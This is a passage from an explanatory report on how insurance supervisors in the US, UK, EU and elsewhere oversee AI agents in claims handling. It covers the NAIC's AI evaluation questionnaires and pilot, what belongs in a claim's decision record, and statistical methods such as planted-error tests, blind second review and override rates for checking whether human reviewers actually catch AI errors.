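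The other is the FCA's September 2026 review of how firms use the most advanced AI models in cyber security. Firms told the FCA that the models were useful only with guardrails, such as limits on permissions, human approval for higher-risk actions and controls on access to sensitive systems (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). A claims agent needs largely the same controls, but the firms were describing how they find weaknesses in their own computer systems. The law firm TLT nevertheless tells insurers to treat the findings as an early sign of supervisory focus, and refers to oversight that the FCA "now clearly expects". A&O Shearman, another law firm, notes in *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) that the FCA only summarised what firms had reported and introduced no new rules, guidance or expectations. This second reading is safer, though an insurer whose agent lacked any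 of these guardrails would struggle to justify that to its supervisor.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted in November 2025 on guidelines for managing AI risk that cover AI agents. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's binding standard on operational risk, CPS 230, has applied since July 2025 and lists claims processing among an insurer's critical operations. It would cover a claims agent that broke down after a cyclone, although the standard is not about AI. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has issued guidance on AI that calls for board accountability and human oversight, according to Khaleej Times.

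In the United States, the NAIC's model bulletin predates insurers' use of agents, but its request that insurers set limits on automation suits agents well. Lawson and colleagues date the first pilots to early 2025 and expect regulators to remain concerned about agents' transparency, bias and accountability. In 2025 the NAIC debated whether to write a model law on AI. Consumer groups wanted uniform standards to prevent harm from decisions made without human oversight, while the industry replied that existing law might be enough. Another model law might require outside suppliers of data and models to hold a licence. This would matter more for agents than for older tools if insurers build agents on a technology company's platform. State Farm, for example, is a launch partner for OpenAI's platform for building and managing agents, according to Lehtmets.

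### From approving decisions to approving authority

No supervisor has announced what it will expect of agents in future, so what follows is inference. For simple payments, the most likely change is that supervisors will focus less on who approved each decision and more on who approved the agent's authority to decide.

Insurers already limit the authority of the people who settle claims. A new handler may settle claims up to a certain sum, and a more senior one has a higher limit. Many insurers also let outside firms settle claims under a written authority that sets the types of claim and the largest payment, and then audit a sample of the files. An AI agent could have a similar written authority. It might let the agent settle water-damage claims up to €2,000, request photographs and book a plumber, but not refuse a claim, access or change bank details, or continue when the file contains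 evidence of two possible causes. A named senior manager would sign the authority, and it would lapse after six months or whenever the model or its instructions changed.

The main reason to expect this is that a person cannot meaningfully approve 16,000 choices a day. If a supervisor insisted on it, staff would click to approve each choice without properly reviewing it. The IAIS has already said that AI may call for more emphasis on monitoring outcomes, and Mills describes people moving from approval towards observation. A written authority also lets a supervisor compare what the agent was allowed to do with what it did.

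The evidence would also rely more on step logs and tests than on signatures. A signature on a file shows that someone was present, but a step log can show that the agent used the wrong version of a policy, and a test can show whether the process would catch the error. For example, an insurer could change the date of loss in 100 copies of old claims, run them through the whole chain and count how many a later step or a reviewer corrects. An examiner would learn more from that number than from 100 signatures. Good logs and tests therefore give an insurer a fair argument for fewer approvals, which it would not have without them.

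Data protection law is the largest obstacle to approving an agent's authority in advance instead of approving each decision. In its draft, the ICO expects a person to be involved in every decision, so a manager's approval of the agent's authority in March would not count as involvement in a claim the agent decides in October. The argument that the manager decided in advance fits a fixed rule better than an agent that evaluates the customer's information. The agent's decisions would therefore probably count as solely automated, so the insurer would have to provide the safeguards in British law and, in the EU, rely on an exception to Article 22. It would take on these new duties as soon as it stopped approving each decision, even if its insurance supervisor accepted the change.

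Supervisors might instead demand a person's approval for every decision if there were a serious failure, such as an agent wrongly refusing thousands of claims after a flood. Hielkema's remark suggests that they are cautious to begin with. The shift to approving authority seems more likely than not for small payments, where a mistake mostly costs the insurer money and the customer has little to dispute, but much less likely for refusals.

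### Why refusals may stay case by case

California, Arizona, Nebraska and other American states require by statute that a qualified person take part in decisions to refuse medical care. Supervisors cannot relax these laws. Only legislatures can, and they are instead adding such requirements, with several new acts in 2026. Arizona requires a medical director to review each refusal individually, and a written authority for an AI agent, however careful, does not meet that requirement.

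These laws also limit the steps that come before a refusal. Insurers will find it harder to comply with the Texas ban on software that decides even "partly" if they use an agent that reads the request, selects the records, applies the criteria and drafts the refusal than if they use a tool that only makes a recommendation. California's ban on delay could apply to an agent that repeatedly asked for more records because the treatment looked unnecessary, even if it never issued a refusal.

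The strongest grounds for these laws, harm to patients and accountability, would still apply if the software improved. Insurers seem to accept similar reasoning outside health insurance, since Suncorp and Allianz send rejections to staff although no such law requires them to. They presumably expect customers, journalists and courts to treat a wrongful refusal by a machine more harshly than an overpayment.

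This argument has two weaknesses. First, the statutes apply to medical care, and Florida's attempt to cover other lines failed, so the woman with the fallen ceiling is protected only by general claims law, data protection law where it applies, and her insurer's internal policy, which the insurer can change. Second, if agents become clearly more reliable than the people who check them, patients who wait days for a physician to confirm a correct refusal will have a reasonable complaint. A legislature might then let an agent issue the clearest refusals, for example where the policy ended a year before the treatment. These refusals involve no medical judgment, and several of the current statutes may not cover them anyway.

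Even where the law still requires a person to approve each refusal, that approval can also become mostly a formality. If an agent has chosen the date, the policy, the clause and the evidence, the reviewer approves a case whose parts all agree. To check that the approval is meaningful, a supervisor would have to ask what the reviewer opened before signing. In the water-damage claim, it would be enough for the reviewer to read the customer's two sentences before the draft.

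## The records a supervisor can ask for

An examiner can find out what the reviewer opened before signing only if the insurer recorded it. A *decision record* is the stored data, rules, system version, outputs and human actions that let someone reconstruct a past decision. Supervisors mostly ask for other things in their published lists, such as inventories of systems, test results, governance policies and supplier contracts. An insurer could have all of these in order and still be unable to show why it refused a particular claim.

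### The list in the NAIC's bulletin

The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin lists items that an insurance department may request in an investigation or a market conduct action, which is a review of how an insurer treats its customers. The department can ask for the written AI programme that the insurer should have, evidence that the insurer adopted it, a description of any systems it leaves out, and the policies and training materials that staff work from. It can also ask for proof that staff follow the programme, such as inventories of models, records of where the data came from, the thresholds that control a model, and documents on validation, testing and drift. For systems from a supplier, it can request the contract, the insurer's checks before buying and any later audits.

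Optro's *NAIC AI Model Bulletin*, a software vendor's guide, recommends that audit, risk and compliance teams start with this list. Optro also reports that no formal enforcement action under an adopted bulletin had become public by early 2026. The state's examination laws give the department the right to demand documents, and the list is open-ended, so an examiner could ask for a whole claim file. But the list's closest reference to a reviewer is an item on constraints and controls on automation, which an insurer can answer with a policy document.

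### The NAIC's questionnaires for examiners

An NAIC working group of state regulators has since written questionnaires that examiners can send to insurers. The group developed them as the AI Systems Evaluation Tool and renamed them the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement in 2026. Examiners may use all four parts, called exhibits, or none, alongside the NAIC's existing examination handbooks. The working group says its questions about an insurer's AI programme create no new requirements, but an insurer cannot ignore the questions when an examiner sends them under the state's examination powers.

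The NAIC (2026) published version 5.0 in full at the end of August. In Exhibit A, the insurer counts its AI systems by area of business. Claims have their own row, which includes assigning adjusters. Other rows cover prior authorisation, fraud, customer service and sorting claims after a catastrophe. For each row, the insurer also counts the models that directly affect consumers or have a material financial impact, and says how many are generative or agentic.

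The examiner can also request an inventory of each model's use and inherent risk. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, so an insurer should not rate a claims model as low-risk just because a person approves its refusals. The IAIS, however, takes human participation into account when rating a system.

Under the NAIC's definitions, a system has a direct consumer impact if it automates a decision, such as refusing or settling a claim, or advises the person who makes it. A system that provides information without suggesting a decision counts only as "support". The tool that summarised a 140-page income protection file and omitted the specialist's letter would therefore probably not appear in the consumer impact columns, though the insurer would still have to include it in the total number of systems.

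Exhibit B covers governance, and the examiner chooses between a narrative version and a checklist. The narrative version contains the main question on human involvement. For systems with a direct consumer impact, the insurer must describe whether there is a human in the loop, whether transactions are high-volume, how it finds and resolves errors, and whether it reduced staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question could be the most useful, because the answer can help an examiner work out whether the remaining handlers had time to review the files. The checklist covers staff training and complaints caused by AI but not human review, so an examiner who chose only the checklist would not learn whether anyone reviews the refusals.

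Both versions of Exhibit B also cover systems from suppliers, and the narrative version extends to outside firms that handle claims for the insurer. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* therefore says the Supplement could regulate such firms indirectly.

Exhibit C has 15 items on each high-risk model, including its version number, its limitations, the date of its last test and how the insurer checks it against unfair claims settlement laws. The insurer sets the criteria for high risk. It must also say whether the model automates, augments or supports a decision. "Augment" means the model advises the person who makes the decision, but no item in the exhibit covers what that person does.

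Exhibit D lists types of data, such as aerial images, weather, medical data and loss experience, and the insurer names the source of each one it uses. An examiner could learn from this that a claims model relies on a supplier's weather data, but not that an agent retrieved the wrong version of one customer's policy.

### What the 2026 pilot found

Press reports give different numbers of states in the pilot because the number grew. On 10 February 2026, Rodriguez (2026) reported in *NAIC targets March launch for AI evaluation pilot* that at least nine would take part. Later that month, InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* named eleven, and the law firm Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* recorded the increase to twelve. The NAIC lists the twelve as Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania,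 Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia, Wisconsin and California, which was added late.

The pilot began in March and was due to run through September, though the NAIC expected some states to finish later. Most states selected between one and ten insurers, and two sent questions to more than ten, according to the working group's minutes (NAIC, June 2026). Some states used the questionnaires within examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as separate inquiries. Each state could change or add questions.

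The NAIC does not appear to have published a separate report on the pilot's results, but its changes to the form give some indication of them. Staff added an example of when an examiner might narrow the inquiry, because insurers in the pilot had often received several exhibits. They also clarified what counts as material, and where an insurer should report on a whole AI system or on a single model within it. These changes concern the form itself and don't show whether insurers' answers were accurate or whether their reviewers caught mistakes.

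In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group that the most consistent answer he gets from insurers about governance is that a human is in the loop. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, asked whether written procedures were appearing. Imsirovic replied that most of this information came through conversations and that he had not seen much documentation. AM Best does not collect such documents systematically, so this is one analyst's impression.

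Imsirovic suggested that an insurer should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. That is better evidence than a written oversight policy, but an insurer would choose its best example. An examiner would learn more by choosing the files herself, such as every leak claim the insurer refused on a particular day.

### What the NAIC has changed since

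Version 7.0 of the NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement added guidance on human review, especially for AI agents, according to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). Examiners should consider whether a reviewer can in practice change a decision or pass it to someone more senior, and whether the insurer has records of reviewers doing so. They should also consider the reviewer's qualifications, and whether measures such as override and escalation rates show that the review works.

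The working group also clarified that examiners request supporting documents so that they do not have to rely on an insurer's description alone. It left the standard of proof to the existing handbooks and declined to adopt the formal evidence frameworks that several commenters had proposed. An insurer therefore knows that an examiner may check its claims about human review, but not how much evidence will be enough.

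The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's meeting of 14–17 November 2026, and Legal 500's article, dated 18 November, still described this as a plan. Adoption would not make the Supplement binding, because examiners could still choose not to use it.

Connecticut, one of the pilot states, has proposed going further, with continuing tests of AI in underwriting and claims and a requirement that insurers have mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions. Rodriguez (2026) reported the proposal on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. To recognise an unauthorised action, an insurer would need a record of what it had allowed the system to do and of what the system did.

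### Records in the EIOPA and IAIS papers

An annex to EIOPA's 2025 opinion on AI governance gives an example table of records. The table covers the reasons for using AI, how the system fits into the insurer's other technology, the staff who designed and implemented it, the collection and preparation of data, the technical choices, the code, and the system's performance and security. With these records, an insurer could explain how it built a model, and perhaps rebuild it, but it would need other records to explain why it refused a particular claim.

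The IAIS also included a table of records in an annex to its 2025 paper. Neither table gives insurers a template for an individual claim file.

The IAIS's question bank on AI governance and risk management, which its members received in 2026, may be more specific, but only members can read it. Supervisors have a reason to keep it private, since an insurer that knows the questions can prepare polished answers. But an insurer that first learns during an examination that the supervisor wants a record cannot start storing it in time. American bank supervisors have been more open. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a framework in September 2026 with sample questions, lists of documents to request and guidance on AI agents, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026).

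### An evidence file for the water-damage claim

The published lists mostly cover the model and the people who govern it, and include little about what a reviewer saw and did. The water-damage claim shows what is missing. An agent misread the customer's notice as a slow leak dating from April, and the error carried through to a draft refusal. Suppose a handler approved the draft two days later, the insurer sent it, and an examiner now asks for the file.

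Claim-file law varies by place, so the table assumes the house is in California, one of the pilot states. California's claims regulations require an insurer to keep all documents, notes and work papers that reasonably pertain to a claim. These records must be detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct pertinent events and their dates. A written refusal must state its grounds, including the policy terms the insurer relies on.

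"Named in guidance" means a supervisor has named the item in guidance or questions for insurers, even if only for the system as a whole. "Inferred" means the item follows from the purpose of the review, but no insurance supervisor appears to have named it for individual claims.

| Item | What it would contain here | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's notice and photographs, with dates | Her two sentences, including "Saturday night", and the pictures of the ceiling | Required by law |
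| Policy wording | The June renewal, with the clause on sudden escapes of water and the €300 excess | Required by law |
| Model name and version | The release that ran on the day of the claim | Named in guidance |
| Prompt version | The written instructions the agent followed at each step | Inferred |
| Data retrieved | The outdated policy version and the fields passed from step to step | Inferred |
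| Step log | Eight entries, the first of which records a slow leak from April | Inferred |
| Recommendation | The draft refusal, the €1,400 estimate and the fraud score | Inferred |
| Reviewer's screen | The one-page summary exactly as the handler saw it | Inferred |
| Documents opened and time spent | No original documents; 31 seconds | Inferred |
| Reviewer's authority and qualifications | Whether she could pay €4,500 without a manager's approval | Named in guidance |
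| Reviewer's reasons | "Gradual damage, agreed" | Named in guidance if she overrode the system; otherwise inferred |
| Notice to the customer | The refusal letter, with the exclusion and the facts behind it | Required by law |

The law mostly requires records that claims departments already kept before they had AI. The inferred items cover the period between the customer's notice and the refusal letter, when the mistake happened. An examiner in California could argue that the agent's misreading is a pertinent event, which would make the step log and the recommendation part of the legally required file. That argument seems strong, but no court or supervisor appears to have ruled on it.

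In the EU, if the agent refused the claim by itself, the GDPR would entitle the customer to a meaningful explanation, and the insurer could hardly write an accurate one without the step log. Whether the agent or a person decided, she could also request a copy of her personal data, which would probably include much of the log. In Britain, the ICO asks companies in its draft guidance on automated decisions to record how a person was involved, so a British insurer would have more reason to keep the reviewer's notes.

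The insurer should store the AI-generated summary itself, which it may not be able to reproduce. A generative model can write a different summary from the same documents, and the supplier may withdraw the version that wrote the first one. The system also has to write the log as it runs, because an account that staff write after a complaint would show what they believed had happened, which may differ from what the system did.

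### Why a name and a time do not suffice

Many insurers could produce a record of the refusal such as "Approved, handler 4417, Wednesday, 10:42". The entry proves that someone used the handler's account to approve the refusal. It would look the same if the handler had read the customer's notice and telephoned the customer before refusing.

If the record holds only a name and a time, three different failures would leave the same entry. The insurer would correct the agent's instructions if the agent misread the notice, redesign the page if it hid the notice from the handler, and look at the handler's training and workload if she had the notice in front of her and ignored it. The handler is the one person the insurer can identify from such an entry, so it will probably blame her. A detailed record can protect the reviewer as well as the customer, and here the full file shows that the page she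 received didn't include the customer's words.

A record of how long a handler spent on a claim is useful mainly when the time is short. A handler who spent thirty-one seconds on a one-page summary cannot also have studied the policy and the photographs in that time. Twenty minutes would be weak evidence of a careful review, since she may have left the page open. A list of the documents she opened is better evidence, though it doesn't prove that she understood them.

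The handler's written reasons help only if they refer to the facts of the case. If 400 files in a month contain "gradual damage, agreed", handlers probably picked the phrase from a menu. A reason such as "stain since April, no sign of a sudden leak in the photographs" can be wrong, but an examiner can check it against the photographs.

The insurer also can't find other customers with the same problem from a name and a time alone. Without the prompt version and the step log, it would have to reread every leak claim it refused.

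### Objections over burden

Insurers have objected to the NAIC's questionnaires since the first drafts. In a joint letter in December 2025, trade groups complained that the pilot was one-sided, had no defined duration and could lead to penalties (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Ommen had described the questionnaires as an optional aid to understanding insurers' practices and controls (InsuranceNewsNet, *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*). That description is only partly reassuring, because an examiner who learns that an insurer refuses valid claims is unlikely to disregard it.

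The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, objected in more detail in a letter to the working group in July 2026. It feared that several states would send similar requests, and it asked for wording that would let insurers give every state the same answer. It called Exhibit D burdensome and "of limited regulatory value". It also argued that the definition of an AI system was broad enough to include fixed formulas and older statistical models, which regulators already understand.

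The working group accepted part of this. Under version 5.0, an insurer can reuse an answer it has already given to any state, and the examiner may accept it if it is still current. An insurer can also offer its existing inventory in place of Exhibit A. By version 7.0, Exhibit D covered only high-risk models, and examiners could choose to leave out older predictive models and rule-based systems altogether, although insurers had wanted a fixed exclusion.

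The ACLI supported its argument about older models with an EIOPA analysis, which found that their risks come mainly from governance and business practices, not the type of model. This is a good reason to ask fewer technical questions about these models, but not to exempt them from questions about governance. A simple model that refuses claims can harm customers if nobody reviews the refusals properly.

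The working group also kept questions on how insurers discover unsanctioned AI use and decide when a general-purpose tool becomes high-risk. Insurers objected that the questions could cover routine office software. But a handler who pastes a medical file into a chatbot and decides the claim from its summary has made the chatbot part of the decision, and a count of approved claims systems would not include it.

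Staff have to fill in a questionnaire by hand, but the system can store most of an evidence file as it works. If the prompts, step log and summary take up half a megabyte per claim, an insurer that handles 2,000 claims a day, 250 days a year, would store 250 gigabytes a year, about as much as a laptop holds. Connecting old claims software to the new tools, protecting the data and making it searchable cost more than storage. A small insurer that rents its software may depend on its supplier for all of this, so it should ask for the log before it signs the contract.

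Claims staff can also fairly object that an insurer that records which pages a handler opens, and for how long, is monitoring her work closely. If managers use the data to rank handlers by speed, they will discourage the careful reading that the record was meant to show. An insurer could give access only to the team that checks the quality of reviews, and delete the timings after a set period while keeping the documents and reasons for as long as the claim file.

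### Confidentiality and trade secrets

The ACLI also wanted the Supplement to state how it would protect insurers' answers. Under version 5.0, regulators hold the information confidential "consistent with the requesting state's relevant authority", and they should cite the laws that protect it when they request it. The working group had said in February that states would rely on their examination powers for confidentiality, according to Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*.

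Insurers have good reason to worry about confidentiality, because some states sent the questionnaires outside a formal examination, and the laws that keep examination papers secret may not cover an informal inquiry. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive A NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) advises insurers to treat a request as an early examination inquiry, secure confidentiality and protect their trade secrets. A state could remove most of the problem by making its request under its examination powers and naming the confidentiality law in the letter.

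Secrecy is easiest to justify for source code, model weights and fraud rules, because competitors could copy a model and fraudsters could study the rules. An examiner can usually understand a refusal without these, from what the system received, what it produced and what the handler saw. Most of that is the customer's own information. The court in the UnitedHealth case similarly left the source code out of its order. The prompt is harder to classify because a supplier may regard it as a trade secret, but an instruction such as "list the reasons to doubt this claim" could explain a whole series of refusals. The supplier could let the examiner read it in confidence, much as the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling provides for authorities and courts.

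Insurers may be more reluctant to keep detailed records because customers' lawyers could obtain them. A log showing that a handler spent 31 seconds on a claim and opened no documents would be damaging in court. But an insurer with no records has to rely on the handler's memory of one claim among thousands to show that she read the file.

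## Measures that show whether oversight works

An insurer has to measure results across many files to learn how many of the system's mistakes its claims department catches, because a decision record can show only that one handler read one file. The easiest figure to produce is the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers change. On its own it is weak evidence, because a low rate can mean either that the system is rarely wrong or that reviewers rarely notice its mistakes.

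### The same override rate at two insurers

Let *e* be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right recommendations that they wrongly change. The override rate is:

ec + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors reviewers fix, and the second is the errors they introduce. Suppose *f* is 0.2% at two hypothetical insurers. At insurer A, the system is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers correct 90% of its errors. At insurer B, the system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers correct 18% of its errors.

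| Per 10,000 recommendations | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors corrected | 180 | 180 |
| Errors let through | 20 | 820 |
| Right recommendations wrongly changed | 20 | 18 |
| Override rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 90% | 91% |

Insurer B lets through 41 times as many errors as Insurer A, but the override rate doesn't show this. The last row is also misleading. The software vendor Kovrr, in *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures*, suggests also checking whether reviewers were right when they disagreed with the system. That check takes little work, since there are only about 200 overrides to reread, and it shows how often reviewers override correct recommendations. But it gives both insurers almost the same score, because it leaves out the errors that nobody noticed.

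The override rate is more useful once the insurer has a separate estimate of the system's error rate, *e*. Reviewers must override the system to correct an error, so the share of errors they catch, *c*, is at most the override rate divided by *e*. Spanish police, for example, use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) that an external audit found officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. If VioGén was wrong in 5% of cases, the officers could have caught every error, but if it was wrong in 30%, they caught at most one in six.

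A high override rate is also ambiguous, because it may reflect careful reviewers or a bad system. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

### Planted-error tests

The most direct way to estimate *c* is to give reviewers errors the insurer knows about. Staff choose closed claims on which experienced handlers agree, attach a wrong recommendation to a copy of each, and mix the copies into the ordinary queue. They then count how many of the wrong recommendations the reviewers correct.

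Software called Threat Image Projection tests security screeners by inserting pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and telling them at once whether they found or missed each one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends it as a model for people who oversee automated decisions, partly because reviewers lose concentration when real errors are rare, but the EDPS gives no catch rates. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, proposed a similar test, which it calls "mystery shopping", in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). An organisation would repeatedly introduce misleading data or outputs and check whether its assessors detect them.

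Suppose an insurer plants 60 errors and its reviewers catch 51, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval, by the Wilson method, runs from about 74% to 92%, so the insurer cannot claim that its reviewers catch at least 80% of errors like these. Sixty cases are still enough to tell the two hypothetical insurers apart, since reviewers at insurer A would catch about 54 and those at insurer B about 11.

A tighter claim needs many more cases, because halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times the sample:

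| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 51 | 74% to 92% |
| 200 | 170 | 79% to 89% |
| 500 | 425 | 82% to 88% |
| 1,200 | 1,020 | 83% to 87% |

If reviewers catch 85% of planted errors, the insurer would need to plant about 260 to support the statement that they catch at least 80%. An insurer that handles 2,000 claims a day and plants one error in every hundred would reach that number in 13 working days. A small insurer might need a year, and its reviewers or its system could change during that time.

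The overall catch rate can also hide a lower rate in the cases that matter most. If 45 of the 60 errors were in repair estimates and 15 in injury claims, reviewers might have caught 41 of the first group and 10 of the second. The rate for injury claims would then be 67%, with an interval from 42% to 85%, which is too wide to be much use. The intervals also assume that each catch is independent. If one of five reviewers accounts for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is larger, and the problem to fix may be specific to that reviewer.

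The type of planted error affects the result as much as the number does. Reviewers will catch nearly every estimate in the wrong currency. An insurer learns more by planting errors like those its system makes, such as a misapplied exclusion or a summary that omits the decisive letter, along with the persuasive reasons the system would give. In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. The insurer should also plant both overpayments and underpayments, because overpayments alone would test only how well staff protect the insurer's money.

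The test needs recommendations known to be correct as well as known errors, because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. *Signal detection theory*, from psychology, separates a person's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before acting (the criterion). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the theory to people who work with AI advice.

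Suppose Maria catches 90% of wrong recommendations but also changes 10% of the right ones, while Jon catches 59% and changes 1%. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, they are equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but Maria objects more readily. Over 10,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong, Maria would miss 20 wrong recommendations and change 980 right ones. Jon would miss about 80 and change 98. If the wrong recommendations are refusals of surgery, the insurer should prefer Maria's threshold for objecting and can ask Jon to adopt it. To reduce both kinds of mistake, it has to give them better information or training.

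Insurers can also learn from a missed error what to repair. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that treats monitoring as signal detection, distinguishes whether the relevant information was available to the overseer, whether she noticed it, and how she interpreted it. Like a detailed decision record, these distinctions help the insurer decide whether to change the page she sees or the training she receives.

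### Blind second review of a random sample

Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes the insurer anticipated. To find other mistakes, a second person has to reassess a random sample of real claims from the original documents, without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The insurer then compares the three answers.

The review must be blind, because a second reader who sees the first decision is likely to lean towards it. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which one person confirms or challenges another's decision, from parallel review, in which both decide independently. Its checklist recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on individuals, and that organisations record how often these people disagree.

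If the second reviewers are always right, a sample of 500 files would contain about two wrong final decisions at insurer A and about 42 at insurer B. The sample also gives an estimate of the system's error rate, which planted tests cannot. But it gives a poor estimate of *c* when the system makes few errors. Only ten of insurer A's 500 files would contain a wrong recommendation, too few to judge the reviewers. Sampling and planted tests therefore work best together.

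Precision depends on the number of files in the sample and hardly at all on the number of claims, so 500 files are nearly as informative about 500,000 claims as about 10,000. Sampling a fixed percentage can therefore waste reviewers' time. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate. At 2,000 claims a day, that is 200 files, which would take 50 hours a day at 15 minutes each. This is more time than five reviewers have for their ordinary cases. Reviewing 500 files a quarter would take 125 hours.

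Refusals need their own sample. If 6% of decisions are refusals, 500 random files include only about 30. Even if the second reviewers found no mistakes in a separate sample of 300 refusals, the true error rate among refusals could still be as high as 1%.

The EDPS warns that sampling happens after the decision, when the customer may already have been harmed, and that it does not protect people outside the sample. The second problem is worse if the system fails more often for a particular group. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An insurer that does this must weight the results before reporting an overall error rate, or its claims handling will look worse than it is.

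### Review time and outcomes by customer group

An average review time has the same weakness as an override rate, because it can be identical for good and poor oversight. The five reviewers with an average of 54 seconds a case could spend that time on every file, or they could spend 30 seconds on each of 1,900 simple claims and eight and a half minutes on each of the other 100. The second arrangement is far better for customers. The useful figure is the typical time for each type of case, compared with the amount of reading it requires.

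The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens thinks that no single time limit suits every context. It suggests doing several trial runs with the assessors, on synthetic data if necessary, to find out how long they usually need. An insurer could do this for ten types of claim in a week, then investigate when actual times fall well below the trial times. In *Human in the Loop*, Kovrr more simply suggests comparing the number of approvals with the working hours available, which would have been enough to raise questions about Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim.

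Comparing refusal rates, payment amounts and delays for similar claims by district, age or language can reveal errors that are too thinly spread to see in single files. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, a trade article, recommends that audits look for errors concentrated in particular products or populations. The IAIS suggests dashboards that track fairness measures across customer segments over time. Where insurers hold no data on characteristics such as ethnicity, the IAIS mentions collecting it if the law allows, or using census figures for each postcode.

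Insurers cannot rely on reviewers to remove such differences. The EDPS describes an experiment by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and some had no AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests before fairness.

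A difference between groups is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove unfairness. One district may have older roofs, or the difference may be due to chance. If an insurer refuses 8% of claims in one district and 6% in another, it needs about 1,250 claims from each for that gap to be statistically significant by the usual test. The best follow-up is a blind second review of refusals in both districts, because it lets the insurer compare wrong refusals rather than all refusals.

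### Decisions with and without the AI

None of these measures shows whether a person and the software together decide claims better than either one alone. An insurer can test this by randomly dividing closed claims with agreed answers into three sets. Handlers decide one set without the AI and another with it, and the software decides the third alone. Knight also recommends testing whether the combined workflow improves accuracy, equity and consistency.

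*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) made this comparison in the criminal courts, examining a judge's decisions with and without recommendations from a risk assessment tool, the PSA. The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate or the shares of false positives and false negatives, and the estimates were fairly precise. When overriding the tool, the judge was not necessarily right.

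An insurer with a similar result would have to ask what it was trying to achieve. If handlers with the AI are as accurate as handlers without it, the software may still be worth having for the time it saves. If handlers with the AI are no more accurate than the software alone, the insurer cannot justify the review as a way of catching errors, though it may have other reasons to keep a person involved. The comparison also guards against holding software to a standard that people have not met. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* refers to evidence that many refusals by human reviewers and by older, non-AI algorithms are also wrong.

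A version that takes less work uses each file twice. The handler records her own answer before she sees the recommendation, and may then change it. The EDPS reports that some AI-assisted radiology already follows this order, which can reduce automation bias. The two answers show how the recommendation influenced her. If handlers in 200 files move from a wrong answer to a right one 20 times and from right to wrong 12 times, the net gain is eight correct decisions, and the insurer can study the 12 files to learn how the AI misleads people. Because handlers must first work out an answer to every test file unaided, few insurers would have the staff time to do this for all claims.

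### Where these measures fail

Reviewers may recognise planted cases. A copied claim may have an old invoice date or a customer whose telephone number does not work, and colleagues will warn one another. The catch rate then measures how well staff spot tests. An insurer can update the dates, change the cases often and compare the time reviewers spend on planted and real files, since a large difference suggests that they can tell them apart. Planting too many errors will probably make reviewers more alert than usual. If the real error rate is 2% and the insurer plants another 5%, reviewers see wrong recommendations more than three times as often. The extra alertness may be good for customers, but the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers do in a normal month.

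Disagreement over the right answer, as in Suncorp's example of the fallen tree, is harder to solve. If second reviewers are themselves wrong in 3% of files, a blind review at insurer A would appear to find mistakes in roughly 3.4% of final decisions, when the true figure is 0.4%. A third person can settle the disputed files after reading both sets of reasons. For planted tests, the insurer should use only cases with a clear answer, which leaves out the difficult claims on which reviewers probably do worst. The rate at which two careful people disagree is still worth reporting, because a review process cannot be shown to be more accurate than the answers used to measure it.

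A planted error can also harm a real person. In the test above, reviewers missed nine of the 60 errors. If the insurer had planted them in live claims and not blocked the resulting letters, nine customers would have received wrong decisions. Test copies of claims should therefore carry no working contact or bank details, and the system should block every payment, letter and fraud warning they produce. The EDPS checklist recommends injecting anomalies only where this does not affect individuals or impair the operators' performance. Leaving some live claims unreviewed and checking them later can also harm customers, and Kovrr considers it unacceptable in most regulated settings.

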